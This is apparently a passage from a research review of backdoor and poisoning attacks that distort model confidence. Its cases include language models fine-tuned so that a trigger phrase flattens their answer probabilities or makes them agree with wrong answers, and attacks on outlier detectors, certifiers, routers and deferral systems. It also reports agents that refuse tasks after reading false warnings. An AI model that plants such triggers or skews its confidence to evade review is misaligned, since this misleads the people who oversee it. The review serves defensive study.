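A backdoored model gives ordinary confidence scores unless its input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase or a small mark on an image. The attacker can therefore choose which cases to distort after the model is in use. Mirage, by contrast, lowers confidence for a group fixed during training, so an auditor who examines that group can find the effect without knowing a trigger.

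*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a simple example of a backdoor that changes answers. A small language model learns to answer factual questions correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. The attacker adds training examples that begin with "Quartz ledger:", in which the model agrees with the user's wrong answer. Without the phrase, the trained model still answers about 88% of questions correctly, as it would have without the attack. With the phrase, it repeats almost any mistake the user makes. The owner doesn't know the phrase, so an ordinary accuracy test won't detect the backdoor.

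### Why tests on ordinary inputs miss the distortion

If a share $r$ of the test cases contains the trigger, its effect on their confidence can change ECE by at most $2r$, by the bound derived earlier. If one hospital referral in 1,000 contains the attacker's phrase, ECE changes by at most 0.002, even if the phrase raises the model's confidence from 40% to 99%. If the hospital tests the model before anyone has sent a triggered referral, $r$ is 0 and the test cannot detect the trigger.

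The usual repairs fail because they rely on clean validation cases, which show no shift in confidence. An operator who uses these cases to reset the threshold leaves it where it was, and the triggered cases fall on the wrong side of it. Fitting a temperature to clean cases does not correct the triggered ones either.

Conformal prediction maintains its average coverage under poisoning without a trigger, but a backdoor can invalidate the coverage guarantee because triggered cases do not resemble the calibration cases. A trigger that made the model certain of a wrong label could reduce coverage to zero on triggered cases while leaving it at 90% on all other cases.

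To show that a backdoor changes only confidence, an experiment has to measure both labels and confidence, with and without the trigger. Most published attacks do worst at keeping labels unchanged on triggered inputs.

### A backdoor against a language model's uncertainty

Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty is Fragile*, planted triggers that lower language models' confidence in their answers to multiple-choice questions. (This is a different group from Zeng, Yue and colleagues.) A language model that answers with a letter assigns a probability to each option, so it works as a classifier for these questions.

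The attacker fine-tunes a published model and passes on the altered version. The attacker doesn't need to know the original training data but must control the fine-tuning, including the loss function. Someone who could only contribute examples to another developer's training could not carry out the attack in this form.

Before fine-tuning, the model answers every training question, and its own answers become the labels. The attacker then adds the trigger to half of the examples. The loss is

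$$\mathcal L=\lambda\sum_{k=1}^{K}u_k\log\frac{u_k}{p_k(x')}\;-\;\log p_y(x),$$

where $x'$ is a question with the trigger, $x$ is one without it, and $y$ is the model's original answer to $x$. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which pulls the triggered probabilities towards a target $u$. For a uniform target, every $u_k$ is $1/K$. The last term is ordinary cross-entropy, which keeps the answers to clean questions as they were, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two.

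With an exactly uniform target, this formula does nothing to preserve the answer to a triggered question, because if all six options have a probability of 1/6, chance decides which one ranks first. In their code, Zeng and colleagues therefore gave the correct answer a slightly higher target than the others. Mirage uses the same kind of target.

As with Mirage, an attacker could use soft labels instead of altering the loss. If a developer trained on triggered questions that the attacker had labeled with $u$, the model would learn the same backdoor.

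The researchers tried three kinds of trigger:

- A text trigger is a short string inserted between the answer options and the closing word "Answer:".
- A syntactic trigger is a small change of wording. The simplest one replaces "Answer:" with "The answer is".
- A style trigger is a change of manner. GPT-4 rewrote the instructions before the question in Shakespearean English.

The syntactic trigger is hard to recognise as a trigger because it is an ordinary phrase. For the same reason, users could set it off by accident, which might lead someone to investigate.

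### Results on four language models

The training data were 2,000 questions, 500 from each of four sets that test general knowledge, reading comprehension, everyday inference and replies in a dialogue. Each question had four ordinary options plus "I don't know" and "none of the above". The main test used a fifth set, on summarising documents. Another test used four-option questions from US medical licensing exams.

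Zeng and colleagues measured uncertainty by entropy and by the size of the conformal prediction set. Entropy, $-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$, is 0 when one option has all the probability and reaches its maximum, about 1.79 for six options, when all are equally likely. An attack succeeded on a question under the first measure if the trigger raised the entropy, and under the second if the attacked model's prediction set was larger than the original model's. The researchers reported the lower of the two success rates.

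Each cell in the table gives accuracy without the trigger, accuracy with it, and the success rate, in per cent.

| Test | LLaMa3-8B | QWen2-7B | Mistral-7B | Yi-34B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text trigger | 62.6 → 64.2, 100 | 60.0 → 53.2, 100 | 74.6 → 63.4, 100 | 73.8 → 76.8, 97.2 |
| Syntactic trigger | 61.0 → 59.8, 100 | 60.2 → 61.0, 100 | 72.8 → 71.0, 100 | 75.2 → 75.8, 96.4 |
| Style trigger | 62.4 → 64.0, 100 | 59.2 → 61.0, 100 | 70.6 → 70.4, 100 | 74.4 → 72.4, 93.6 |
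| Text trigger, step-by-step prompt | 61.4 → 62.8, 100 | 61.4 → 56.0, 100 | 73.6 → 68.2, 76.8 | 73.8 → 72.6, 95.6 |
| Text trigger, medical questions | 62.8 → 59.4, 100 | 63.8 → 49.0, 98.7 | 46.5 → 44.4, 57.2 | 60.9 → 57.3, 93.5 |

The backdoor took little training to plant. On QWen2-7B, the success rate levelled off after about 1,000 training steps, when the model had been trained on half of the 2,000 questions. The backdoor also worked on new subjects and with a prompt that asked the model to reason step by step, although much less reliably on Mistral.

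The success rate shows little about how far confidence moved, because any rise in entropy counts. If confidence falls from 90% to 89% and the other five options share the difference, entropy rises from 0.49 to 0.52 and the attack counts as a success on that question. The set-size measure is stricter because sets grow by whole labels. A reported rate of 100% on this measure means that the set gained at least one label on every test question, which is better evidence of a substantial effect.

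Mistral's 57.2% on medical questions is much weaker. A trigger that moved entropy up or down at random would score about 50% on the entropy measure. A random change would score lower on the set-size measure, because sets that stay the same size count as failures. The reported success rates don't include a proper baseline, which would come from giving the same prompts to the unmodified models.

Flat probabilities also do not guarantee larger sets. Under the basic conformal score, six equally likely options all enter the set if the threshold $\hat q$ is at least 5/6, and none enters if it is lower. Most of these models answered 60% to 75% of the questions correctly, so 90% coverage on clean questions probably requires a threshold high enough to include all six. For a model that is 99% accurate, the threshold could be low enough that the trigger produces an empty set. The operator would then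 have to decide whether the empty set indicates extreme uncertainty or a software fault.

### Whether the answers stayed the same

The results in *Uncertainty is Fragile* only partly support its abstract, which describes the top answer as unchanged. With the text trigger, Mistral's accuracy fell by 11.2 points, so at least 11.2% of its answers changed. QWen2-7B lost 14.8 points on medical questions. The syntactic and style triggers changed accuracy by at most two points on any model, but even for these, the results do not include a count of changed answers.

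The answer also stays the same only if the software always picks the most probable option. Language models often generate text by sampling, which picks each option at random according to its probability. Suppose the trigger leaves the original answer with a probability of 25% and each of the other five options with 15%. Software that picks the top option still returns the original answer every time, but software that samples returns a different answer three times out of four.

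All the experiments lowered confidence. An attacker who wanted a doubtful answer to bypass human review would instead need a trigger that raises the model's confidence to near certainty without changing its answer. Reversing the target distribution seems straightforward, but Zeng and colleagues did not test it.

Ordinary language-model backdoors can produce high confidence as a side effect. *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that a backdoored model produces the attacker's chosen text with abnormally high and steady confidence. This shows that a model can learn to produce high-confidence output in response to a trigger. But the attacker planted that output, so the finding doesn't show that a trigger can inflate confidence in the model's own answer.

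### Newer models and confidence stated in words

The four language models date from 2023 and 2024 and are far behind current ones. No published work appears to have repeated the attack on newer models, used a trigger to induce overconfidence without changing the answer, or planted a backdoor in the confidence a model states in words. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) lists no earlier attack as a baseline for the uncertainty backdoor. *Jailbreaks for Black-Box Uncertainty Quantification in Large Reasoning Models* (Biéchy, Eichler and colleagues, September 2026) still cited only three works on manipulating apparent uncertainty through prompts: *Uncertainty is Fragile* and two studies of test-time attacks by Obadinma and co-authors.

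The attack may not work on current reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. These steps largely determine the answer, so a trigger might have to disturb the reasoning itself. Biéchy and colleagues also note that operators may not have access to a production model's logits. An operator can instead ask the same question several times and use the most common answer's share as the confidence. A backdoor that flattened the probabilities would lower that share, but it could also change which answer was most common.

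Reasoning models tend to be overconfident after reinforcement learning, and their answers vary little when the question is repeated. Biéchy and colleagues made the answers vary more without any poisoning, by adding a random string to the prompt or drawing one of the prompt's words in text characters. The best of these changes reduced ECE by an average of 15.8% compared with simple repetition, across four models including GPT-5.6 Luna. Researchers testing a planted trigger on such a model would therefore need to check how much of the effect any odd string would produce.

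Stated confidence may be easier to attack than probabilities, because the answer and the confidence number are separate pieces of text and one can change without the other. The closest published attack, by Obadinma and Zhu, adds a string to the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every user's question) and leaves training alone. They used an evolutionary search to combine words from a list of about 2,000 related to uncertainty into strings that lower a trained model's stated confidence. The same string can be reused on any number of questions. Someone who could edit a company's system prompt would thus gain some of the power of a backdoor, but the string would affect every user and be visible to anyone who read the prompt.

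Other backdoors make a model refuse to answer. *BackdoorLLM* (2024), a benchmark of such attacks, includes triggers that force a fixed refusal such as "I am sorry", a form of denial of service. A refusal can also look like real uncertainty. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026), small models learned a backdoor by imitating a larger model's probabilities. When the trigger appeared, some replied that they did not understand the question or lacked the ability to answer it, although they answered the same question without the trigger. Of 60 refusals by the smallest models, 14 named the trigger as the problem, which could expose the attack. A system that hands refused questions to a person would handle these cases the same way as low-confidence ones. However, the user gets no answer, so the attack is easier to notice than a change in confidence.

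### Turning an outlier detector upside down

The attack by Zeng, Yue and colleagues makes a model accept one unfamiliar input, chosen before training, without any trigger. *Backdooring Outlier Detection Methods* (Taghavi and Mirzaei, 2024) uses triggers that work on many inputs. An "in-trigger" makes an unfamiliar image look familiar to the detector, and an "out-trigger" makes a familiar image look unfamiliar.

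Their attacker holds 10% of the training set, replaces it with poisoned images, and has no influence over the rest of the data or the training. The attacker trains a substitute model on that 10% to design the triggers.

In-triggers require unfamiliar images, which the attacker is assumed not to have. The attacker therefore distorts familiar images, for instance by rotating or blurring them, until they no longer resemble the originals. Each class has its own trigger, a faint pattern computed to make the substitute model assign distorted images to that class. The attacker adds the pattern to the distorted images, labels them with the class, and puts them in the training set. The victim's model learns to assign unfamiliar images with the pattern to a known class.

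For out-triggers, the attacker computes faint patterns that lower the substitute model's confidence without changing its predicted label. No pixel changes by more than 4 steps on a scale of 255. The attacker adds each selected image, with its pattern, to the training set $K$ times, once with every possible label. An ideal learner would then give each label a probability of $1/K$. Using only the correct labels would instead teach the victim's model to associate the pattern with the class and make it more confident.

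Taghavi and Mirzaei measured detection by the AUC, the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen familiar image a higher score than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. Guessing gives 50%, and 0% means that every unfamiliar image scored higher than every familiar one. The unfamiliar images in the table were rare street objects, unknown faces, brain scans showing cognitive impairment, and photographs from other datasets.

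| Familiar data | AUC without triggers | AUC with triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, common street objects | 84.1% | 2.3% |
| PubFig, faces of known people | 97.9% | 2.7% |
| ADNI, brain scans without impairment | 95.3% | 1.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.3% | 7.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 90.5% | 9.3% |

When triggers are present, the detector ranks almost every pair in the wrong order. Nine earlier backdoors, designed to change labels, only lowered the AUC on Cityscapes to between 44% and 60%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

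These AUCs come from the simplest detector, which uses softmax confidence, but other detectors failed as well. On Cityscapes, the AUC fell from 79.7% to 7.3% for ODIN, which adjusts the softmax temperature and slightly alters the image before scoring it. It fell from 83.9% to 2.5% for a detector that measures the distance to similar training images in the network's internal representation, and from 80.2% to 5.1% for one that fits a statistical model to the data. The distance-based detector does not use softmax scores, so switching to another score computed from the same network would not have helped.

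The attack only partly preserved predicted labels. Accuracy on Cityscapes was 90.5% without triggers and 79.3% with them, whereas BadNets, a standard label-changing backdoor, reduced it to 11.6%. A drop of 11 points is still too large for an attack meant to preserve labels. The trigger in *CUBA* (2025) also spreads confidence evenly over a chosen set of classes, but its purpose is to make the model misclassify images across them.

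The detection results are hard to interpret for two reasons. Every model in the published tables is poisoned, so the tables do not show how well an unpoisoned detector would have done on ordinary images, or how much the poisons reduced that performance. The triggers are also adversarial patterns, which often fool models other than the one they were designed on, so some of the effect might appear in an unpoisoned model too. That part would be a test-time attack. Running the triggers on an unpoisoned model would answer both questions.

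The lowest AUCs also require the attacker to alter every test image, adding an out-trigger to familiar images and an in-trigger to unfamiliar ones. A real attacker might only want to get one unfamiliar object past the detector. The paper reports conflicting results for attacks that use only one kind of trigger. One table gives an AUC on Cityscapes of 19.8% with in-triggers alone and 8.4% with out-triggers alone, while another gives 2.5% and 2.8%.

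The method needs more data as the number of classes grows, since each selected image must appear with every label. Taghavi and Mirzaei give the condition as $2K^2\le n$, where $K$ is the number of classes and $n$ is the number of images the attacker holds. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes and so requires 20,000 images, but 10% of its training set is only 5,000. The CIFAR-100 result therefore needs an explanation, and the researchers might have used the dataset's 20 broad classes. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the poisoned detector's AUC was 39.1% even without triggers, which is worse than guessing, so any owner who tested the detector would reject it.

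### Making a certifier withhold its guarantee

Some systems act on a prediction only if a program called a certifier can prove that no small change to the input would alter the predicted label. For images, a small change is one that alters no pixel by more than $\varepsilon$, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the proof fails, the system abstains and uses a fallback such as a human reviewer. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, planted triggers that make the proof fail.

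The certifier's verdict is a different score from softmax confidence. For each label, the certifiers in this study compute a lower limit $\underline z_k$ and an upper limit $\overline z_k$ on the logit over all permitted changes. They certify the prediction $\hat y$ if

$$\underline z_{\hat y}>\overline z_k\quad\text{for every other label }k.$$

Suppose a model with two labels gives logits of 5 and 1, or 98% confidence. If small changes could move each logit by up to 3, the predicted label's logit could fall to 2 and the other label's could rise to 4. Because these ranges overlap, the certifier gives no guarantee, and the system abstains despite the high confidence. Softmax confidence could therefore look normal throughout the attack.

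Lorenz and colleagues designed two attacks. In the direct attack, the attacker trains the model and supplies it to the victim. The loss combines the usual terms for accuracy and certified robustness on clean images with a term for triggered images:

$$\max\Bigl(0,\ \min_{k\ne y}\bigl(\underline z_y-\overline z_k\bigr)\Bigr).$$

This term is positive while the true label $y$ can be certified, and reaches 0 once any other label's upper limit reaches the lower limit of $y$. An optional additional term rewards correct labels on triggered images.

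In the indirect attack, the victim trains the model and the attacker only contributes data. The attacker adds randomly labeled images containing the trigger, numbering 1% of the clean training set. In both attacks, the trigger is a white 4×4-pixel square in the top left corner.

The table shows results for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Certified robustness is the share of predictions with a guarantee, whether or not the label is right. Adversarial training adds altered images to the training data to make a model more stable, and provable training optimises the certifier's limits directly. Accuracy is averaged over models trained for different values of $\varepsilon$.

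| Attack | $\varepsilon$ | Certified with the trigger, honest → attacked model | Attacked model's accuracy with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.04 | 95.7% → 10.5% | 46.9% |
| Direct, with the term for correct labels | 0.05 | 94.8% → 0% | 98.6% |
| Indirect, ordinary training | 0.02 | 88.3% → 15.6% | 29.3% |
| Indirect, adversarial training | 0.02 | 92.3% → 15.7% | 30.9% |
| Indirect, provable training | 0.02 | 97.2% → 33.8% | 8.8% |
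| Indirect, provable training | 0.05 | 94.8% → 93.6% | 8.8% |

Only the direct attack with the extra term preserved the predicted labels. On triggered images, it reduced certified robustness by 95 points but left accuracy at 98.6%. On clean images, accuracy and certified robustness stayed within about one point of those of the model trained without the attack. This attack requires control of the training, but the abstract attributes the drop of up to 95 points to adding 1% of poisoned data.

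The data-only attack lowered certified robustness by up to 77 points in the main experiments. In a separate test with ordinary training, adding 1% of poisoned images lowered it from 88.3% to 3.5%, and adding 0.5% was nearly as effective. But most triggered images also got the wrong label. Random labels don't favor the true label, so a model trained on them won't necessarily keep its original prediction. Lorenz and colleagues consider this unimportant, because a victim who doesn't know the trigger cannot measure accuracy on triggered images. This argument holds for detection before deployment, but once the system is running, a reviewer who received the cases rejected as unproven would see that most of their labels were wrong.

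The last row of the table shows the opposite failure. With provable training and a large $\varepsilon$, the certifier still guaranteed 93.6% of predictions on triggered images, although few of the predicted labels were correct. Lorenz and colleagues suggest that this kind of training rewards stability so strongly that the model produces arbitrary but stable labels. A system that relied on the certifier would act on those wrong labels without using its fallback.

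The data-only attack also worked on photographs of German traffic signs. With provable training and $\varepsilon=0.005$, certified robustness on triggered signs fell from 83.0% to 40.8%, and accuracy fell from 90.0% to 29.1%. On a larger network at the same $\varepsilon$, the certifier guaranteed only 20% of predictions on clean images and 10% on triggered ones, so its operator would have to use the fallback for most cases even without an attack.

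### Triggers that target a routing decision

Related backdoors target the mechanism that sets how much computation an input receives. Some networks use less computation on easy inputs. In *The Dark Side of Dynamic Routing Neural Networks*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) planted a trigger that makes these networks less efficient, while the computation used on clean images stayed almost the same. Such networks often stop at an early layer once confidence is high enough, and the main experiments in *Weaponizing the Exit* (2026) used a threshold of 0.9. That paper leaks private information about inputs by manipulating the layer at which they leave the network.

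Some systems with several language models use a separate router to pick a model for each question. *Life-Cycle Routing Vulnerabilities of LLM Router* (2025) tested backdoors against such routers and found that those built on deep neural networks were the most vulnerable. Routers that need no training were the most robust because they have no learned parameters for an attacker to corrupt. *When Efficiency Backfires* (2026) describes another approach, in which a cascade can ask the answering model for its own confidence and pass the question to a stronger model if that confidence is low. A backdoor that changed the reported confidence would control the routing without altering the router, but the published router experiments do not test this.

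## Effects on abstention, human review and other decisions that use confidence

Few experiments on confidence poisoning measure its effect on the decisions that depend on confidence scores. Those that do usually simulate the decision with a simple rule, such as a threshold, and count the cases that fall on the wrong side of it.

### Heart-rhythm triage

Lee and colleagues applied their temperature attack to three tasks. In the first, ten participants jointly trained a network to recognise abnormal heart rhythms, using the MIT-BIH arrhythmia database. The task simulated a clinic where a clinician checks every prediction with confidence below a threshold and the software accepts the rest.

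At a confidence threshold of 0.9, the underconfidence attack, with a training temperature of 0.2, raised the number of correct labels sent for review from 1,647 without an attack to 8,465, about five times as many. The overconfidence attack, with a training temperature of 5, raised the number of wrong labels left unreviewed from 250 to 1,812, about seven times as many. Lee and colleagues call these "missed critical cases", but the count includes every unreviewed wrong label, whether or not the patient was in danger.

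Lee and colleagues report that accuracy stayed largely unchanged in all three tasks, but they give no accuracy figures for this one. If the number of errors did stay the same, it was at least 1,812, so clinicians reviewing the unpoisoned model's predictions caught at least 1,562 of them, or nearly one for every needless review. The underconfidence attack added 6,818 needless reviews and could have exposed at most 250 more errors, so there were at least 27 more needless reviews for each additional error caught.

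Under Chow's rule, a threshold of 0.9 suits a clinic where a review costs a tenth as much as an error. At that ratio, and with the number of errors fixed, the overconfidence attack adds a loss equal to between 1,241 and 1,406 errors, while the underconfidence attack adds between 457 and 682. The ranges allow for different numbers of reviews saved by the first attack and errors caught by the second. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, deflating confidence did more damage than inflating it, because it sent every case to a person and each review cost twice as much as here.

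The type of harm also depends on the clinic's rule. Lee and colleagues mention another common rule, under which the software alerts a clinician when the probability of an abnormal rhythm exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is high, underconfidence would suppress alerts instead of adding reviews, because fewer abnormal recordings would exceed it. The experiment covers only the rule that sends low-confidence predictions for review.

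The simulated clinic never changes its threshold. A real clinic that suddenly had five times as many needless reviews would probably investigate, or at least lower the threshold, which would undo much of the damage. An overconfidence attack gives the clinic less reason to act, because its immediate effect is to reduce the number of reviews.

The simulation also assumes that clinicians have unlimited time. Suppose the classifier makes 1,812 errors and the underconfidence attack sends all of them for review, along with the 8,465 correct predictions. A clinic that has time for only 4,000 of these 10,277 reviews and does them in random order would catch about 705 errors. Without the attack, it would have caught 1,562 in about 3,200 reviews. An attack that lowers confidence can therefore let more errors through, even though it sends every error for review. Reviewing the least confident predictions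 first would avoid most of this loss.

### Object detection and text generation

The second task was to find objects in street images. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned DETR, a detector that predicts 100 boxes per image and gives each one a probability of containing "no object". The software keeps a box if this probability is below a threshold. At a threshold of 0.3, it kept far too many boxes from the model trained at a temperature of 0.2 and almost none from the model trained at 5. A self-driving car using the first model might brake for objects that do not exist, while one using the second might fail to detect the car in front.

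Lee and colleagues attribute these failures to underconfidence and overconfidence about "no object". This explanation is incomplete for the model that drew almost no boxes. If the unpoisoned model gives a guess a 90% probability of being a car, an attack that only raises confidence would increase that probability and lower the probability of "no object", so the box should remain. The loss of nearly all boxes suggests that many predicted labels changed from an object to "no object", which an ordinary accuracy test would detect. The case study does not report detection accuracy.

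The third task used GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. It generated text by top-$p$ sampling, which draws each word from the smallest set of likely words whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. Underconfidence spreads probability over more words, so this set grows to include unsuitable ones. In the published example, the honestly trained model continues a sentence about Abraham Lincoln coherently, while the model trained at a temperature of 0.5 repeats itself, becomes inaccurate and produces garbled words.

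This is a single example, with no measure of how often such failures occurred and no example of overconfidence. Anyone who read the output would notice that something was wrong. An operator could also correct much of the underconfidence by sampling at a lower temperature. The heart-rhythm experiment is therefore much better evidence than the other two of harm that would go unnoticed.

### What a constantly triggered fallback costs

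Lorenz and colleagues analysed what happens when an attack on a certifier makes a system use its fallback constantly. Their analysis also applies when low confidence is the cause. They distinguish fallbacks that give worse answers from those that use more resources or give no answer.

A simpler model or a set of handwritten rules can always answer, but usually less accurately. If the system abstains on a share $a$ of cases, its average utility is

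$$u_{\text{total}}=(1-a)\,u_{\text{model}}+a\,u_{\text{fallback}}.$$

The system stays available, but its answers get worse as $a$ rises. Lorenz and colleagues call this a loss of integrity.

A human reviewer or a slower, more precise certifier can maintain the quality of the answers, but at a higher cost. Because the original model always runs first, the average cost per case is

$$c_{\text{total}}=c_{\text{model}}+a\,c_{\text{fallback}}.$$

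An attack that lowers confidence reduces availability, because it sends more inputs to a fallback such as human review, and any real system has a limited budget for that. The fallback can also be to do nothing. For example, a login system can refuse access to someone it cannot identify reliably, and a self-driving car can stop.

Lorenz and colleagues estimate that a person takes roughly a thousand times as long as a model to classify an input. Suppose a person also costs a thousand times as much and reviews every image for which the model gets no guarantee. On handwritten digits, one of their models without a backdoor got no guarantee for 5.2% of images, so the average cost per image would be 53 times that of running the model alone. Their strongest label-preserving backdoor removed the guarantee from every image with the trigger. If all images carried the trigger, the average cost would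 rise to 1,001 times that of the model alone, or 19 times the usual average. If a tenth did, it would rise to about 148 times that of the model alone, or nearly three times the usual average.

Much smaller changes can overwhelm a service with a fixed staff. Suppose the hospital receives 1,000 referrals a week, its software normally defers 200, and its clinicians can review 250. If an attack raises deferrals to 300, the backlog grows by 50 a week and reaches 500 after ten weeks. The hospital might respond by lowering the confidence threshold for all patients. If the attacker had deflated confidence for only one group, the lower threshold would also let the software act on genuinely doubtful referrals for other patients.

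The utility formula is less accurate when the fallback depends on confidence, because it uses one average for the model, and a model is normally more accurate on the cases where it is confident. The formula therefore underestimates the utility lost when the model is forced to defer those cases, and overestimates the loss when it defers only doubtful ones. If the reviewers are more accurate than the model, more deferral even improves the answers until the staff run out of time. Overconfidence instead lowers $a$ and makes the system cheaper to run, so a manager who judged it by review costs would see an improvement.

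Lorenz and colleagues illustrate the threat with two hypothetical attacks. In one, a supplier sells a carmaker a traffic-sign classifier with a backdoor, and an inconspicuous sticker on a sign forces passing cars that use the classifier to hand control to their drivers. In the other, an attacker poisons public malware data that an app store uses to train its scanner. The attacker could place the trigger, a harmless-looking piece of code, in a library that many developers use. Those developers would unknowingly submit apps that need manual review, and the store's reviewers could become too busy to release any updates.

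AI agents that act through software tools can abstain too often even without training-time poisoning. Xiao (2026), in *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, added false compliance warnings to documents that agents read while working on 51 tasks. The warnings stopped the model gemini-3-flash from completing 9.8% of the tasks. Adding an instruction to put caution first raised this share to 86.3%, although the model still completed 96% of the tasks when the documents contained no false warnings. For two other models, the same instruction raised the share from 21.6% to 64.7% and from 27.5% to 41.2%.

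Extra caution is probably also a danger in systems that use confidence thresholds, because the higher the threshold, the less an attacker has to lower a score to trigger the fallback. The cause is harder to trace in a poisoned classifier, though, because its low scores come with no explanation. Some of the agents that Xiao tested cited the false warning when they stopped, so an investigator could find it.

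### Systems that learn when to defer

Instead of applying a fixed threshold, some systems learn from data when to answer and when to pass a case to an expert. In this approach, called learning to defer, the training data include each expert's answers as well as the correct labels. The system can therefore learn that a particular doctor is good at one kind of case and poor at another. For an input with true label $y$, the loss to minimise is

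$$\ell=\begin{cases}\mathbf 1[\hat y\ne y]&\text{if the system answers }\hat y,\\[3pt]\alpha_j\,\mathbf 1[m_j\ne y]+\beta_j&\text{if it defers to expert }j,\end{cases}$$

where $m_j$ is the expert's answer, $\beta_j$ is the cost of asking, and $\alpha_j$ sets the price of the expert's mistakes.

In *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025) attacked systems in which the classifier and experts are already fixed and only the rule for assigning cases to them is learned. Small changes to the input send a case to the wrong expert. An attacker might do this to lower accuracy, overload one expert or earn money, for instance by sending more cases to a colluding specialist who charges per case.

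The analysis keeps every expert's answer fixed, so all the harm comes from sending cases to the wrong expert. In this respect, the attack resembles one that changes confidence without changing labels. On CIFAR-100, the system's accuracy fell from 72.8% to 17.2%. Steering cases to a deliberately weak expert reduced it to 13.4%, while steering them to either of two stronger experts left it at 54.4% or 45.4%. The damage from a wrong referral therefore depends greatly on which expert receives the case, so it can't be measured by counting deferred cases alone.

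In a second study, *Adversarial Robustness in One-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, Montreuil, Yu and colleagues (2025) attacked systems that learn to classify and defer at the same time. These attacks can change the system's own label as well as the referral. The table gives accuracy in per cent for all three image tasks. The steered attack targets the weak expert on CIFAR-100 and a random label or expert on the other two tasks.

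| Task | Training | No attack | General attack | Steered attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, allocation only | Standard | 72.8 | 17.2 | 13.4 |
| | Robust | 67.0 | 49.8 | 64.8 |
| CIFAR-10, joint training | Standard | 82.7 | 27.5 | 19.8 |
| | Robust | 75.6 | 52.0 | 68.7 |
| Skin images in 7 classes, joint training | Standard | 83.4 | 30.8 | 27.1 |
| | Robust | 81.8 | 71.1 | 80.7 |

Robust training, which prepares the system for altered inputs, recovers much of the lost accuracy. However, it lowers accuracy by six or seven points on ordinary CIFAR images and by less than two on the skin images. The experts in these image tests were other networks or simulations that gave correct answers at a chosen rate, not people, so the results don't show how a doctor would respond to many unsuitable cases.

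Both studies alter inputs after training. No published study appears to have poisoned the training data of a system that learns to defer to people, although those data offer an attacker an unusual target. With one expert, $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$, a standard version of the training loss is

$$-\log p_y-\mathbf 1[m=y]\log p_{\text{defer}}.$$

In a region where label $k$ has frequency $\pi_k$ and the expert is recorded as correct a fraction $q$ of the time, an ideal learner's outputs are proportional to the $\pi_k$ and $q$. The learner defers when $q$ exceeds the largest $\pi_k$.

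Suppose the most common label is right for 80% of cases in the region and the expert is right for 95%, so the system should defer to the expert. If an attacker changes the expert's recorded answer from right to wrong in a fifth of the cases, the expert's recorded accuracy $q$ falls to 75% and the system answers by itself. An audit of the labels alone would miss the attack, because every true label in the training data is still correct. The classifier also still ranks the labels in the same order, but the more accurate expert no longer sees these cases.

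The closest published experiment concerns routers that choose between a weak and a strong language model. Developers often train routers on people's ratings of the models' answers, collected on public sites such as Chatbot Arena. In *Life-Cycle Routing Vulnerabilities of LLM Router*, the attacker submits false ratings so that a trigger makes the router choose a particular model. This succeeded up to 97.93% of the time, compared with up to 72.77% for attacks that only change the question after training. Dishonest ratings are hard to recognise because ratings are matters of opinion. The attack changes neither language model, but it can make the operator pay for the strong model to answer easy questions.

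### People who see the score

Many systems show a person the label and the confidence score and let them decide. A false score then does harm by changing how much the person trusts the label. Lowering a score from 95% to 85% might not affect a system with an 80% threshold, but it could still make a clinician hesitate.

*Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) reports two experiments in which people received advice from an AI system whose confidence was well calibrated, too high or too low. When confidence was too low, participants used good advice less, which the paper calls disuse. This reduced the accuracy they gained by an estimated 9.1 points in one comparison (95% interval 4.8 to 13.3) and 6.2 points in another (2.3 to 10.1).

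These estimates suggest that underconfidence can lead to worse decisions even when nobody is overworked and the advice is correct. They come from a mediation analysis, which separates the direct part of an effect from the part that passes through an intermediate step, here disuse. For overconfidence, the estimated direct effect on accuracy was −1.3 points, with an interval from −3.5 to 0.8. This estimate excludes any harm from following wrong advice more often, so it doesn't show that overconfidence is harmless.

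The miscalibration in these experiments did not come from poisoning. The cause makes little difference to how a person responds to a single score, since they see only the number. But an attacker could lower the model's confidence for only one group of patients. A clinician might then keep trusting the system in general while rejecting its correct advice about that group.

A clinician would find it difficult to notice false confidence from experience. Someone who sees 20 predictions at 95% confidence should expect one error. If the true accuracy is 85%, the expected number is three, but there is still an 18% chance of seeing one error or none. The clinician would also have to learn the correct answer in every case and remember the model's confidence score.

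### Why a real attack could go unrecognised

The evidence on confidence poisoning comes from laboratory experiments and mathematical analysis, not from documented attacks on systems in use. Such attacks may have gone unnoticed, because ordinary monitoring is poorly suited to finding them. Lee and colleagues note that operators typically track accuracy or loss after deployment. Checking calibration requires representative cases with known answers, which operators rarely have. In federated learning, each participant's validation data may also be too limited or too unusual to show what normal confidence looks like.

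Operators often learn the right answer only for the cases that people review. In the heart-rhythm simulation, clinicians would catch at least 1,562 of the unpoisoned model's errors. Under the overconfidence attack, 1,812 errors never reach clinicians, so they would catch far fewer if the total number of errors stayed the same. A clinic that counted only the errors its reviewers found would conclude that the model had improved. The missed errors might be discovered months later, when patients returned with worse symptoms, and each would look like an ordinary misdiagnosis.

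An underconfidence attack leaves more visible traces, such as longer queues and higher costs, but it can still be hard to prove when it leads to refusals. If a lender rejects applicants because its model's confidence is low, it never learns whether they would have repaid, so it has no outcome to compare with the score. A reviewer who later approved some of them could reveal the problem, but only if the lender kept the original scores and reviewed enough applicants from the affected group.

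Even clear evidence of distorted confidence would not show that someone poisoned the model. Label errors, majority-vote labels, unusual training temperatures and changes in the cases the system receives can all produce the same scores without an attack. To establish poisoning, an investigator would need evidence from the training process, such as altered records or the code that a participant ran. In federated learning, that evidence stays on the participants' devices, and in an attack like Mirage, it belongs to the model's owner, who is the attacker.

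## Tests of detection, repair and guarantees

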